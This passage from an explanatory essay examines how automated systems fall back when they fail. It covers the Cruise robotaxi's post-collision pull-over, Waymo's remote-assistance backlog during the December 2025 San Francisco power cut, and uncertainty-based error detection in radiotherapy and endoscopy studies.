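| −2.0 | The software loses track of the pedestrian, and afterwards detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the robotaxi's lane; immediate braking would have avoided contact |
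| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering because something occupies the road ahead |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and the software classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over with the pedestrian underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the robotaxi, which is already moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which slows the robotaxi |
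| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good |

The robotaxi had a suitable fallback but didn't use it. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software could either pull over after a collision or stay where it was, depending on factors such as the location of the impact and its apparent severity. The software misclassified the impact, so the robotaxi pulled over. A map error contributed by keeping the software from recognizing that the robotaxi was already in the outermost lane. The choice of fallback therefore relied on the same understanding of the scene that had just failed.

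Pulling over was meant to achieve what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop, which isn't necessarily the lowest-risk option. He argues that the robotaxi should have needed permission from remote staff before moving again, because its recent data indicated that it had probably hit a pedestrian and then lost track of them. It moved about a twentieth of a second after stopping, too soon for anyone to intervene.

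The investigation found no hardware or software failure in the narrow sense. One camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. The sensor data contained the information needed to recognize the emergency, but that information didn't influence the decision to move.

Two simpler checks worked better. The robotaxi braked for an obstacle it hadn't identified and slowed again when a wheel slipped. Neither required the software to recognize a person under the car. Without the second check, the robotaxi might have continued for up to 100 feet.

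Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and reported that the updated software would have kept the robotaxi stationary in this crash. The update fixes a known error, but that doesn't show how the software would respond if it misclassified another kind of collision.

### Waymo and the December 2025 power cut

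Waymo's robotaxis had the opposite problem on December 20, 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. They could detect that traffic lights were dark, and Waymo had designed them to treat such junctions as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm the decision. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed replies sometimes added to congestion.

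Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually paused its service, told the vehicles to park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose ten people each answer two requests a minute, so together they can handle 20. On a normal day, five requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. If a power cut raises this to 30, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 vehicles are waiting, and a new request takes about 15 minutes to reach the front.

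Waymo says the confirmation requests had worked during smaller power cuts. A large power cut affects many vehicles at the same time, so their requests arrive together, and the average number of requests per mile is a poor guide to how many staff the fallback needs. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, notes that some robotaxis blocked others, so clearing the street could have required moving particular vehicles first. That is difficult if remote assistance handles each vehicle separately.

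Waymo's remedy is to give its vehicles information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it also removes some human checks, so it helps only if the vehicles' own decisions are reliable enough. The remedy also applies only to power cuts. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

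Better novelty detection might have helped the Cruise robotaxi, if the software had then kept the car still. It would have done little for Waymo, whose vehicles already recognized the dark signals, and a more sensitive detector could have made the backlog worse.

### Radiotherapy and endoscopy

In hospitals, the natural fallback is for a clinician to check the system's output before treatment. Van Lente, Pluim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection*, studied whether uncertainty estimates could guide that check. Their network outlines the prostate, bladder and rectum on MRI scans so that clinicians can adapt the radiation plan. They have to work quickly because the patient is lying in the treatment machine.

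The study used 216 scans from 36 patients and tested the network on 65 scans from ten of those patients. Each scan went through the network 50 times with dropout on. The Dice score, which is 100% when two outlines overlap perfectly, was 86% for the prostate, 95% for the bladder and 87% for the rectum. At least 70% of wrongly classified pixels had an uncertainty above 0.10, while at least 97% of correctly classified pixels were at or below 0.05. Much of the uncertainty was at the edges of organs, where clinicians also face ambiguous decisions, so larger uncertain areas are probably more useful as warnings.

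The researchers used a different type of MRI scan, taken from ten healthy volunteers, as unfamiliar data. The Dice scores fell to 65%, 78% and 64%. Average mutual information, which measures disagreement between the passes, perfectly separated these scans from the patients' scans.

This is encouraging but weak evidence for a general novelty detector. A detector that missed 26% of such volunteers would still have about a 5% chance of catching all ten. The researchers also found the perfect separation by comparing the two groups, and did not set a threshold in advance and then test it on new scans. They acknowledge that they tried only one unfamiliar dataset, which differed in both scan settings and anatomy.

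In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) used a larger collection of 6,746 images from inside the digestive tract to train and test five networks, which together classified each image as normal or abnormal. When the researchers divided the images at random into training and test sets, the AUROC was 0.994. When they trained on images of one size and tested on images of other sizes, the AUROC fell to 0.723, and the networks missed 58% of the abnormal images.

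Image size alone may not explain the drop. The second experiment had only 837 images for training and validation, compared with about 5,400 in the first, and image size may also be related to the device or the part of the body. Still, the results from the random split greatly overstated how well the networks would do on images from a different source.

Letting the networks abstain recovered some of the lost accuracy. On the 5,909 test images of other sizes, accuracy was 68.3% when the networks answered every case and 85.2% when they answered only the least uncertain quarter. They would then pass about 4,430 images to a clinician and still get about 220 of the remaining 1,480 wrong. They had correctly classified about 63% of the images they would pass on. The confidence of a single network ranked the cases almost as well as the uncertainty of all five.

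Recalibration reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from 17 percentage points to 4 or less, but it did not make the networks better at telling normal images from abnormal ones.

Both studies used only stored data, so neither tested these methods in live care. Van Lente and colleagues leave it to a future study to test whether highlighting uncertain areas saves clinicians time. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues write that their approach still needs prospective tests at several centres before clinical use.
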